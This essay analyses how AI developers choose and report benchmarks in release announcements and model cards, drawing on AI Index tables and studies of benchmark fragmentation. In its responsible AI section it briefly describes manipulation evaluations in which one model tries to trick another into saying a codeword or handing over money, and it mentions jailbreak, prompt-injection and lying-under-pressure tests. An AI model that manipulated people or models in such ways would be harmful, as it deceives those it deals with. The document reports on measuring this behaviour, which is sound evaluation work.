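A possible case at OpenAI is harder to judge. Chen's *State of Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI included a SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.2 but left the benchmark out of its announcement a week later of GPT-5.2-Codex, the version designed for coding. A disappointing score would explain the omission. But OpenAI later stopped using the benchmark altogether, so it may already have lost confidence in it.

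### What outsiders can and can't catch

The usual reply to this view is that cherry-picking doesn't benefit developers, because rivals and independent testers notice what they leave out. This does sometimes happen. OpenAI changed several scores within hours of announcing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. On a hard mathematics test, the score shown for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimates, and a few of the changes favoured Anthropic.

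OpenAI advertised a score of 99.99% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In independent tests, the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness but 63% with its standard one. The lower score was still the best of any publicly released model.

In these cases outsiders could question a published number, but they are much less likely to catch a result that the developer never publishes. Developers often copy rivals' figures instead of running the tests themselves, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's Terminal-Bench-Science score for GPT-6 Astra when it presented Opus 5.5. Release-day news coverage often starts from the developer's own chart, as in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

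Outsiders cannot repeat a developer's in-house tests, such as OpenAI's hallucination test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of items in that test. Outside benchmarks are not always independent either. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it used to promote its o3 model in 2024. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI and its partner kept the arrangement secret until the o3 release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the benchmark was only verbal.

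The reply also has a difficulty, because readers notice a missing score only if they expected to see it, which requires the benchmark to be something of a norm already. Anthropic's omission of MRCR stood out because the company had advertised the test two months earlier. Readers would not have missed a benchmark that Anthropic had run privately and never mentioned.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of gaming and selective reporting in benchmark scores. Their statistical method estimates a model's capability from its scores, accounting for each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply scores rise with capability. They made one estimate from benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported and another from benchmarks that none had. Models looked more capable on the first set, as they would if developers were inflating their results, but only by 0.12 units, equal to two or three months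 of progress at the rate the study estimated. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so the difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence against large, industry-wide inflation, though the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and could have missed a modest effect. It is much weaker evidence against developers selecting which scores to report from one release to the next. For example, MRCR would count as a reported benchmark because Anthropic had advertised it once, whether or not the company reported its next score. The study received funding from Google DeepMind, which employs two of its five authors.

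### Where the two views make different predictions

Both views can explain why a leading model wins most of the comparisons in its own announcement, so weaker developers' tables are more informative about which view is right. A weaker developer that copies the leader will report the leader's tests even when it loses on them, whereas one that picks tests to suit itself will omit those tests or the competitor that beats it.

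The timing should also differ. A developer that picks the tests that suit it will drop a test when its own result worsens relative to its rivals', and bring it back if the result recovers, rather than wait for the leader to drop it. The most direct check would be to have an independent tester run the same models, under the same conditions, on the benchmarks each announcement included and those it left out. If developers are choosing tests that favor them, each model should do worse against its rivals on the omitted tests than on the included ones.

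If developers pick the tests that suit them, their results tables should also have little overlap. Baack and colleagues found that most benchmarks in 2025 announcements appeared in only one developer's announcements, which fits this explanation. But developers with different products would also report different tests, even if they weren't hiding anything.

The two views also imply different gaps in coverage. If everyone copies the leader, all developers should leave out the same properties. If each developer chooses for itself, companies should often advertise properties that their competitors omit, and a property should go unreported across the industry only when no developer expects to gain by publishing a score for it.

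## The case for everyone using the same tests

Defenders of shared benchmarks think the benefits outweigh the risk of being stuck with an imperfect test. If most companies publish scores on the same tests, customers can compare models, outsiders can check the scores, and researchers can follow progress from year to year. A small developer can also use a test that readers already trust instead of inventing one.

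### Comparing models that share no test

Developers' tests had little in common in 2022. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) chose 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, and found that 30 prominent models had previously been tested on an average of 17.9% of them. The papers introducing two well-known models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, had no dataset in common. The HELM team, based at Stanford University, then ran all 30 models under the same conditions, which raised the average to 96.0%. This cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and took about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips.

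A more recent example comes from India, whose government supports 12 organisations building AI models. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) used published scores to compare Indian models with four leading ones: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Only one of the 12, Sarvam AI, publishes results for a broad range of abilities.

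| Benchmark | Sarvam-105B | Best of the four leading models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.6 | Not reported |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 98.6 | Not reported |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2 | 64.7 |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 49.5 | 91.2 |

Sarvam's best results are on tests that the leading developers have stopped reporting, so they are little help in judging how far behind it is. The other three tests show a large gap, which is useful to know for anyone choosing or funding a model.

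Indian languages have no such common test. Sarvam reports its 105B model's score on IndiVibe, Krutrim reports scores on BharatBench, and the BharatGen consortium reports Param2's scores on SANSKRITI and several translated benchmarks. Nobody can tell from these scores which of the three models handles Hindi best.

However, a small developer benefits from a shared test only while the leading developers keep reporting scores on it, and they can stop without consulting anyone.

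### Outside checks and long records

Outsiders have more reason to examine a test that several companies rely on. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), for example, drew part of its sample from the release reports of five developers and kept only benchmarks that at least two of them cited.

Independent checks of individual scores are still rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These disagreements were visible only because more than one organisation had run the same test. But 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, so readers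 often cannot tell why two scores differ.

Changes in settings can also make a benchmark's scores hard to compare over time. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), Epoch AI gave models a budget of 100,000 tokens on the main part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in July 2025, and a million by November. Any rise in scores between those dates could come partly from the larger budget.

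Evidence from older machine-learning benchmarks eases a more common worry, that a popular test becomes less reliable because everyone tunes their models to it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts that when researchers built a fresh version of ImageNet, the photograph collection, models kept nearly the same order as on the original. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a competition website, that found little substantial over-fitting to the public leaderboards.

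These findings concern rankings, and the scores themselves held up less well on the new images. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) adds that rankings are stable only among models that learned from the same data. Frontier developers train on different data, much of it secret, so the older results are only limited evidence that rankings of their models are stable.

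### How concentrated influence over benchmarks is

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) makes the most detailed case that concentration is useful. It compares 418 models in a Stanford catalogue with a registry of 248 benchmarks kept by the company Evidently AI. Of these, 134 met the study's requirement for a public paper, code and data under an open licence.

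Model-making had spread out. In 2023 alone, 95 organisations released their first model, and the most prolific developer accounted for only about 17% of all the models. To see whether influence over benchmarks had spread in the same way, Cebrian and colleagues gave each benchmark a weight:

a = log(1 + c) + 0.25 log(1 + s)

Here *c* is the number of citations and *s* the number of stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like. With natural logarithms, a benchmark with 1,000 of each has a weight of 8.6. One with 10,000 citations and 1,000 stars has a weight of 10.9, so ten times as many citations increases the weight by only about a quarter. They then divided each benchmark's weight equally among its authors' institutions and added up each institution's total.

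Of the 424 institutions, the top one held about 31% of all influence and the top three held about 49%. The Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that Koch and colleagues applied to datasets, was 0.89. It would be the same if 47 institutions shared all the influence equally and the other 377 had none. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the benchmarks.

Cebrian and colleagues interpret this concentration as a form of coordination. As more organisations release models, often with little documentation, a few familiar tests give everyone a basis for comparing them. That is plausible, but they measured only the concentration, not whether it made results easier to compare or reproduce.

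Their measure is also weak evidence of which tests developers report, because a company can put a benchmark in every model card without adding a citation or star. Only three of the 20 benchmarks they ranked as most influential were on their list of HELM's core scenarios. They also ranked the institutions that write benchmarks by how well connected they are. Google came first, OpenAI came tenth, and six of the top ten were universities. Google's charitable arm partly funded the study but, according to the paper, had no role in the research.

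The affiliations are also uncertain. Cebrian and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for each author's institution at the time of the paper, and "Unknown" ranks seventh among the best-connected institutions. They also did not merge different names for the same institution.

Some of the figures also conflict. A robustness check starts from a Gini coefficient of 0.675 instead of 0.89. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, another measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares, so a top share of 31% would alone contribute 0.096, yet the published total is 0.042. Influence over benchmarks is probably very uneven, but the exact value of 0.89 deserves little weight.

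### What the simulation can explain

Cebrian and colleagues also built a simulation to see what might spread influence more widely. People who want to test a model arrive one at a time. Each either publishes a new benchmark or chooses an existing one, *i*, with probability

Pᵢ = Aᵢ^α exp(−βOᵢ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ^α exp(−βOⱼ)

*Aᵢ* is the benchmark's popularity, and *Oᵢ* is its "over-fit debt", a measure of how worn out it is. Each use adds 1 to both. The exponent α is 1.5, so a benchmark twice as popular as another, and equally worn, is 2.8 times as likely to attract the next person. Cebrian and colleagues describe three settings as policy levers but varied only two.

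| Setting | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| γ | The chance that a new arrival publishes a benchmark | 0.000001 to 0.002 |
| β | How strongly people avoid worn-out benchmarks | 0 to 0.05 |
| δ | How quickly a benchmark's debt shrinks while people use others | 0.1 throughout |

The simulation ran for 10,000 arrivals. Its measure of concentration was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is 1 if everyone uses a single benchmark and 1/*n* if *n* benchmarks are equally popular. When almost no new benchmarks appeared, one benchmark dominated however large the penalty for over-fitting. Once γ, which controls how often new benchmarks appear, reached about 0.0001, the index fell below 0.2 and stayed low at almost any penalty.

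New benchmarks lower concentration because they start without debt and give people an alternative. A penalty can only move people between existing benchmarks. If there is only one, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are equal, so everyone chooses it whatever the value of β.

The formula nevertheless suggests that penalties matter more than Cebrian and colleagues conclude. Suppose an old benchmark has a popularity of 1,000 and a debt of 1,000, while a new one has a popularity of 1 and no debt. Without a penalty, the next person chooses the new benchmark about once in 32,000 times. With β at 0.01, a fifth of the largest value they tried, the chance is 41%. Perhaps a small penalty is enough and a larger one adds little, but without any penalty new benchmarks would rarely be chosen.

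Cebrian and colleagues do not say how many benchmarks existed at the start. When γ is 0.0001, 10,000 arrivals produce one new benchmark on average, but an index below 0.2 requires at least six benchmarks, so most of them must have existed from the start. They also say in their abstract that a rush of new benchmarks can temporarily make coordination harder. This would support keeping to a few tests, but their results cover only long-run concentration.

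### The costs that defenders accept

Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that concentration has drawbacks, including saturation and path dependence. The institution that maintains a popular test decides which tasks to add and how to score them, and developers then build their models to suit those choices.

They also warn of selective visibility, where a few prominent tests draw attention to some properties and away from others. Only 13 of their 134 benchmarks were explicitly about fairness or bias, and four were about toxic language. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 11 commercial releases and found that whenever developers assessed bias, BBQ was either their only test of it or one of two. This makes the results easier to compare, but any kind of bias that BBQ misses is likely to go unnoticed.

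The benefits of shared tests may also be smaller in release announcements than in research. Baack and colleagues argue that companies use the benchmarks they highlight in announcements less as standard measurements than as flexible marketing material. If so, developers' concentration on the same tests can have drawbacks without giving readers much of the comparability that is supposed to justify them.

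### Whether developers need to choose the tests

Developers need to use the same tests for their results to be comparable, but someone else can choose those tests. In the late 1980s that was DARPA, the US defence research agency, which funded much AI research and wanted to know whether it was making progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the agency's money and authority made the common task framework, as it became known, the norm. Competitors use the same training data and measures, and impartial outsiders score their models on data the competitors have not seen. Protein research has a long-running equivalent, CASP, but *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (2025) notes that most of science and engineering still relies on self-reported results.

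Letting developers choose their own benchmarks does not by itself prevent a narrow focus. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the common task framework but warns that fields using it have tended to pursue a single accuracy score at the expense of other qualities. HELM shows that a shared set of tests can be broader. It measures accuracy, bias, toxicity and four other qualities where possible, covering 98 of the 112 possible pairings of a quality with a core scenario. Half of its 42 scenarios had not previously been used in mainstream evaluations of language models.

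Nor does everyone have to use an identical set. The statistical method that Ho and colleagues used to look for inflated scores can also place models on one scale when their tests only partly overlap. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* controls how sharply scores rise. Suppose *k* is 1, one model scores 73% on test P, and another scores 50% on test Q. They have no test in common, but a third model scores 50% on P and 27% on Q. The first model is then one unit more capable than the third, and so is the second, so the first two are equally capable.

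Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities in this way from 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method still needs some shared tests to link the models. It also reduces a model's ability to a single number, so it cannot replace a direct comparison on, say, medical advice in Hindi.

The best argument for letting developers choose their own tests is that they are likely to run them and publish the results, and can replace a saturated test at the next release. An outside body has to persuade developers to take part, as DARPA could do with its funding. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has launched a programme that tests models on hidden data with common scoring, but participation is voluntary. The programme is starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which covers only a small part of what frontier developers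 advertise.

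## Do developers report the same tests?

Baack and colleagues concluded from a year of release announcements that developers' choices of benchmarks in 2025 were highly fragmented. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, reports that developers nearly agree on which tests of ability to use but agree very little on tests of safety. The two accounts are compatible because Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark that developers mentioned, while the Index's researchers checked a short list of well-known ones.

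### Every benchmark in a year of announcements

Baack and colleagues picked 11 prominent developers, using Chatbot Arena and the AI Index's list of notable models as guides. They were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The researchers read the main announcement for each of the 139 models these developers released that year and recorded every benchmark in it. They found none for 27 models. The announcements for the other 112 contained 231 different benchmarks in total.

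Most of these benchmarks were used by only one developer each. The study gives the shares for one to five developers, and the counts and the last row in this table are calculated from those shares.

| Developers that mentioned the benchmark | Benchmarks | Share of the 231 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 30 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23 | 10.0% |
| 4 or 5 | 15 | 6.5% |
| 6 or more | 17 | 7.4% |

Of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used, 89 (38.5% of all benchmarks in the study) appeared in the announcement of only one model. In the other 57 cases, the developer used the benchmark for at least two models. But the study counts versions such as Pro and Flash as separate models, so some of these repeats may come from versions announced together.

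Even the most popular benchmarks were missing from most announcements. AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for school students, appeared in 46.8% of them. MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into other languages, ranked tenth at 24.5%, and HMMT 2025, from another mathematics contest, ranked fifteenth at 16.0%. These percentages fit a total of 94 releases better than 139, probably because the study merged different sizes of the same model and left out announcements without benchmarks.

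The data probably understate the overlap between the benchmarks reported for general-purpose language models. They include models that generate images, sound or video, for which mathematics tests are irrelevant, so their developers report specialised benchmarks. Ten of the 231 benchmarks test these abilities. The study also counts AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 as different benchmarks, although they are consecutive years of the same contest.

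Baack and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by √(*d* × *r*), where *d* is the number of developers that mentioned a benchmark and *r* is the number of releases that did. A benchmark mentioned by eight developers in 18 releases scores 12, while one mentioned by two developers in 32 releases scores only 8. The formula stops the favourites of the most prolific developers from dominating the list. In their discussion, the researchers call GPQA Diamond the most frequently highlighted benchmark, but AIME 2025 ranks first.

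| Benchmark | Overall rank | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Models with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
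| MMMLU | 11 | 8 | 45 | 8 | 19 |

AIME 2025 ranked first overall, although it was third in each region, because the tests ahead of it in one region were reported less often in the other. A buyer comparing a closed American model with a downloadable Chinese one will therefore tend to find fewer tests in common than a buyer comparing two American models.

Chinese developers also seem to overlap more in the benchmarks they report than Western developers do. Of the benchmarks that Western developers mentioned, 70.3% had only one Western user, compared with 64.7% for Chinese developers. Both figures are higher than the overall 63.2% because a test with one Western and one Chinese user is shared overall but not within either region. Chinese developers shared more even though the study included only four of them and seven Western developers, and a smaller group would be expected to share less.

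Developers also disagree about what a shared test measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has put it under instructions, post-training and "text". Someone who reads only the headings could mistake two companies' results on the same test for evidence about different abilities.

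Some of the fragmentation comes from tests that developers make themselves. Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came wholly or partly from a developer that used them on its own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. These tests also tend to be newer, with 52.8% appearing in 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks. But home-made tests can't explain most of the fragmentation, because at least 110 of the benchmarks used by only one developer came from elsewhere. Some home-made tests have also spread, such as SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, which ranked eighth overall.

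Turnover in benchmarks is probably another cause. About 60% of them dated from 2024 or 2025. Over the year, developers gave more space to agents and less to mathematics, coding and general knowledge. All 12 benchmarks of strategic planning, in which a model must work out and carry out intermediate steps, appeared in 2025. When developers start to advertise a new ability, it has no established test, so they can easily choose different ones. The data cover a single year, so they don't show whether developers' choices are becoming more or less alike.

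### A shared core inside a fragmented total

Developers could have a common set of tests even though 63.2% of benchmarks have only one user. Suppose ten developers each report 12 tests, five that everyone reports and seven that nobody else does. Together they report 75 different tests, and 70 of them (93%) have only one user. Yet 42% of each developer's table is shared, and a reader can compare any two models on five tests.

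More generally, if *n* developers each report the same *s* tests and *p* tests that no other developer reports, the share of tests that only one developer reports is *np*/(*s* + *np*). This share rises with *n*, so adding developers makes the industry look more fragmented even if the existing ones change nothing. The shared part of each developer's table stays at *s*/(*s* + *p*).

| Developers | Different tests | Tests with one user | Shared part of each table |
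|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 74% | 42% |
| 5 | 40 | 88% | 42% |
| 10 | 75 | 93% | 42% |
| 50 | 355 | 99% | 42% |

The percentage can be similar when developers share almost no tests. Suppose the ten developers pair off, and each reports one test that its partner also reports and 11 that nobody else does. There are then 115 different tests, and 96% of them are reported by only one developer. That is close to the 93% in the first example, but here most pairs of developers have no test in common.

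One way to tell these situations apart is to count each benchmark once for every developer that mentioned it. The shares that Baack and colleagues published imply between 441 and 526 benchmark-developer pairs, depending on whether six developers or all 11 mentioned each of the 17 most widespread benchmarks. The 146 benchmarks that a single developer mentioned account for only 28% to 33% of the pairs, and the 17 most widespread account for 23% to 36%.

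So at least two-thirds of the entries on developers' lists were tests that another developer also mentioned, and roughly a quarter to a third were tests that most of the 11 developers mentioned. This is much closer to the first example than to the second. The measure is generous, though, because the lists cover a whole year and a benchmark counts as shared even if only two developers mentioned it.

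Seventeen benchmarks were each reported by most of these developers, but none appeared in even half of the announcements, so reporting them was not a consistent norm across releases. The benchmarks would probably appear in a larger share of announcements if only flagship language models were counted.

OpenAI's December 2025 announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, mixes shared and private tests. It reports scores on 25 tests of ability and accuracy, six of which are among the 15 most popular in the ranking by Baack and colleagues. The headline table starts with one of OpenAI's own tests, GDPval, which compares the model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Outsiders cannot run another of its own tests, an internal set of spreadsheet tasks for junior investment bankers. The tables compare GPT-5.2 only with OpenAI's earlier models.

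Readers could still use the shared tests to compare GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores are in Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Gemini scored 37.5% and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 34.5%. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini scored 91.9% and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 92.4%, which is too close to separate the models on a test of 198 questions. Google also advertised a record 23.4% on MathArena Apex, a mathematics test, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a score for it.

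xAI left the common tests out altogether when it announced Grok 4.1 in November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) presents the model as better at creative and emotional conversation. It gives the model's rank on the Arena leaderboard and its results on EQ-Bench3 (role-play scenarios that test emotional intelligence), a creative-writing benchmark and two measures of factual error. There are no scores for mathematics, science or coding, and no explanation of their absence, which is hard to square with a firm norm. Perhaps xAI expected poor comparisons on those tests, or perhaps it simply thought them irrelevant to what it was selling.

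### The AI Index's two lists

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), took one well-known model from each of seven developers and checked which of 18 benchmarks the developer had reported results on. Nine of the benchmarks test capabilities: MMLU or a variant of it, GPQA, AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified, MMMU, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) and τ²-bench (customer service with tools). The other nine, which the Index calls responsible AI benchmarks, test safety, fairness, security, factuality and similar properties.

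| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Responsible AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 63** | **36 (57%)** | **5 (8%)** |

Stanford HAI concluded that almost all frontier developers report the capability tests. This fairly describes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which together reported 30 of a possible 36 results, but Meta, Mistral and xAI reported only 6 of 27. Meta could not have reported τ²-bench when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, because the test had not come out yet.

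The responsible AI total is too low. xAI published a model card on the same day as its announcement, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes three of the nine tests:

- WMDP, which covers knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers. Grok 4.1 answered 87% of the biology questions correctly, against 61% for human experts.
- Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, of which it solved 39%.
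- MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok 4.1 never succeeded.

This raises the total to at least 8 of 63, or 13%. It also means that Claude Opus 4.5 was not the only model with results on more than two of the tests, contrary to what Stanford HAI stated. A borderline case is the score of 72.1% that Google reported for Gemini 3 on SimpleQA Verified, a variant of a test on the responsible AI list. Counting it, as Stanford HAI counted variants of MMLU, would make the total 9 of 63. Even so, developers reported the listed capability tests about four times as often as the listed responsible AI tests.

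The two previous editions have the same kind of tables, which cover five models in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024) and seven in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025).

| Edition | Models | Capability results reported | Responsible AI results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 35 of 45 (78%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| 2025 | 7 | 34 of 42 (81%) | 17 of 63 (27%) |
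| 2026, as published | 7 | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

The 2024 figure in the responsible AI column comes from a different list of tests, so the column's apparent steady decline is not a like-for-like comparison. The 2024 edition used five tests, mostly of toxic language, bias and truthfulness. Only the bias test BBQ remained in 2025, when most of the nine tests covered security, misuse and manipulation.

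The list of tests stayed the same between 2025 and 2026, but most of the fall in reported results came from OpenAI. The 2025 edition included two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4.5, with six results each, so OpenAI supplied 12 of the 17 results. It had also created three of the nine tests, SimpleQA, MakeMeSay and MakeMePay, the last of which has one model try to persuade another to hand over money. The 2026 edition had one OpenAI model with one result. Other developers reported 5 of 45 possible results (11%) in 2025 and 4 of 54 (7%) in 2026, or 7 of 54 (13%) with xAI's missing results included, so there was no clear decline outside OpenAI.

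The choice of benchmarks also affects the comparison between the two columns. Six of the nine lines in the 2026 capability table correspond to benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' top 15. A list of popular tests is bound to show a good deal of agreement, and it leaves out the many tests that only one developer uses.

The Index's researchers also updated the capability list for 2026, dropping one test, replacing AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 and adding four more, but they left the responsible AI list unchanged. As developers switch to newer safety tests, fewer of them will report the old ones, even if they publish as many safety results as before. The card for Grok 4.1 already included several tests not on the list, among them MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure, and AgentHarm, which checks whether an agent refuses malicious tasks. The hacking section of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model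 Card* replaces Cybench with CyberGym and HackerBench.

Adding new tests can also lower the figures. The capability share fell from 81% to 57% in the edition that added four benchmarks, some of which developers had little time to adopt. The models also changed, so the fall is weak evidence that developers now agree less about capabilities.

Even when these tables list two companies' results under the same test, the results may not be comparable. GPT-5.2's only entry in the responsible AI table is for StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For the related model GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI said it adapted StrongREJECT by adding known jailbreaks to examples from its own safety tests. If it did the same for GPT-5.2, the score is not comparable with another company's result on the original StrongREJECT. According to *The 2025 Foundation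 Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies tend to disclose their evaluations of capabilities and risks but give limited information about their methods.

### Safety results inside and outside announcements

Baack and colleagues found no safety or bias benchmarks in any of the announcements. None included a test of how a model portrays race and gender, for example, or of whether it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

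This finding depends partly on what counts as safety. SimpleQA, the eighth most popular benchmark in the same announcements, is on the Index's responsible AI list as a test of factuality. The dataset also has a category for health benchmarks, which the researchers defined as tests of the accuracy and safety of a model's answers. On a broader definition that includes these, developers did advertise some safety results, and at least one of the tests was widely reported.

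Announcements can also include safety scores from tests that have no public name. OpenAI's page on GPT-5.2 has a table of results for conversations about mental health, emotional reliance on the model and self-harm. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.915 on mental health, up from 0.684 for its predecessor. The faster Instant version's score on emotional reliance fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.938. These are internal tests, so readers can see whether OpenAI's models are improving by its own standard but not how they compare with other developers' models.

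Developers put most of their safety results in model cards and system cards, which Baack and colleagues left out because they were studying how companies advertise to the public. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the day the company announced GPT-5.2, has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations and deception. The absence of such tests from announcements is therefore evidence only of what companies choose to promote.

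The results in the cards can be just as hard to compare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists five internal evaluations of safety, tone and unjustified refusals, and gives each result only as a change from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for text safety is −10.4%, with no score for either model. Google DeepMind also warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards, because it has since improved the tests. A customer could not tell from these figures whether Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 was better at handling harmful requests.

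## Do other developers follow the leaders?

If other developers follow the leaders, they should adopt and drop tests soon after the leaders do. The histories of GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam partly match this pattern, but the tests' difficulty and quality can explain most of what happened.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA came out in November 2023 as a tool for safety research. According to Baack and colleagues, its creators wanted questions that experts could answer but other people could not easily check, so that researchers could study how to supervise models whose work is hard to verify. Developers instead used it to advertise their models' knowledge of science.

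Anthropic adopted GPQA early, including it in its results for Claude 3. It released those models on 4 March 2024 and said they could outperform GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude 3 model series with ‘near-human’ capabilities in some areas* (2024). Inflection, a smaller company, reported a GPQA Diamond result for its Inflection-2.5 model the same week, according to Maginative's *Inflection Says Its New 2.5 Model Makes Pi Even Smarter*. The more likely explanation is that both companies had noticed a difficult new test that anyone could use, but Inflection could have been reacting to Anthropic, since running 198 questions takes little time.

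When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it counted GPQA among the "industry-standard benchmarks". Google's *Gemini 2.5* highlighted the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* did so in August, reporting a score of 88.4% for GPT-5 pro. Each company claimed the best score to date, which is equally consistent with developers picking flattering tests and with developers following a norm.

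GPQA Diamond disappeared from two prominent sets of results in the same week. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has no score for it. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, because models had saturated it. Preparing a 200-page card or a revised index takes longer than three days, so neither decision is likely to have caused the other. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking already had scores too close to tell them apart on the test.

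### The rise of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a more likely case of imitation, because a leading developer helped make it. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that programmers had already resolved. The model must resolve the issue without access to the tests that check its fix.

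Some of the hidden tests rejected correct work. One required a warning message worded exactly as programmers had agreed in a discussion the model never saw. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest.

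OpenAI and the original authors released the new set on 13 August 2024 to replace the earlier versions. OpenAI wanted it because the company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, required a measure of how well models could act on their own. The original set had understated models' abilities. With the best publicly available scaffold, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the original.

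Developers had already had the benchmark for more than four months when 2025 began, but Baack and colleagues date it to 2025 and call it by far the most widely adopted of that year's new tests. Its popularity in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of rapid adoption than their date implies. An update dated 24 February 2025 on OpenAI's page may explain the mistake.

OpenAI was the first company to report results on SWE-bench Verified, and other companies followed, as the theory of imitation predicts. Anthropic reported a score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 that August.

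However, SWE-bench was already popular before OpenAI revised it. In announcing the new version, OpenAI called SWE-bench one of the most popular sets of tests for software engineering. The new version had the original authors' support, fewer faulty tasks and software that made it easier to run. A company that already used SWE-bench had good reasons to switch, regardless of who had made the improvements.

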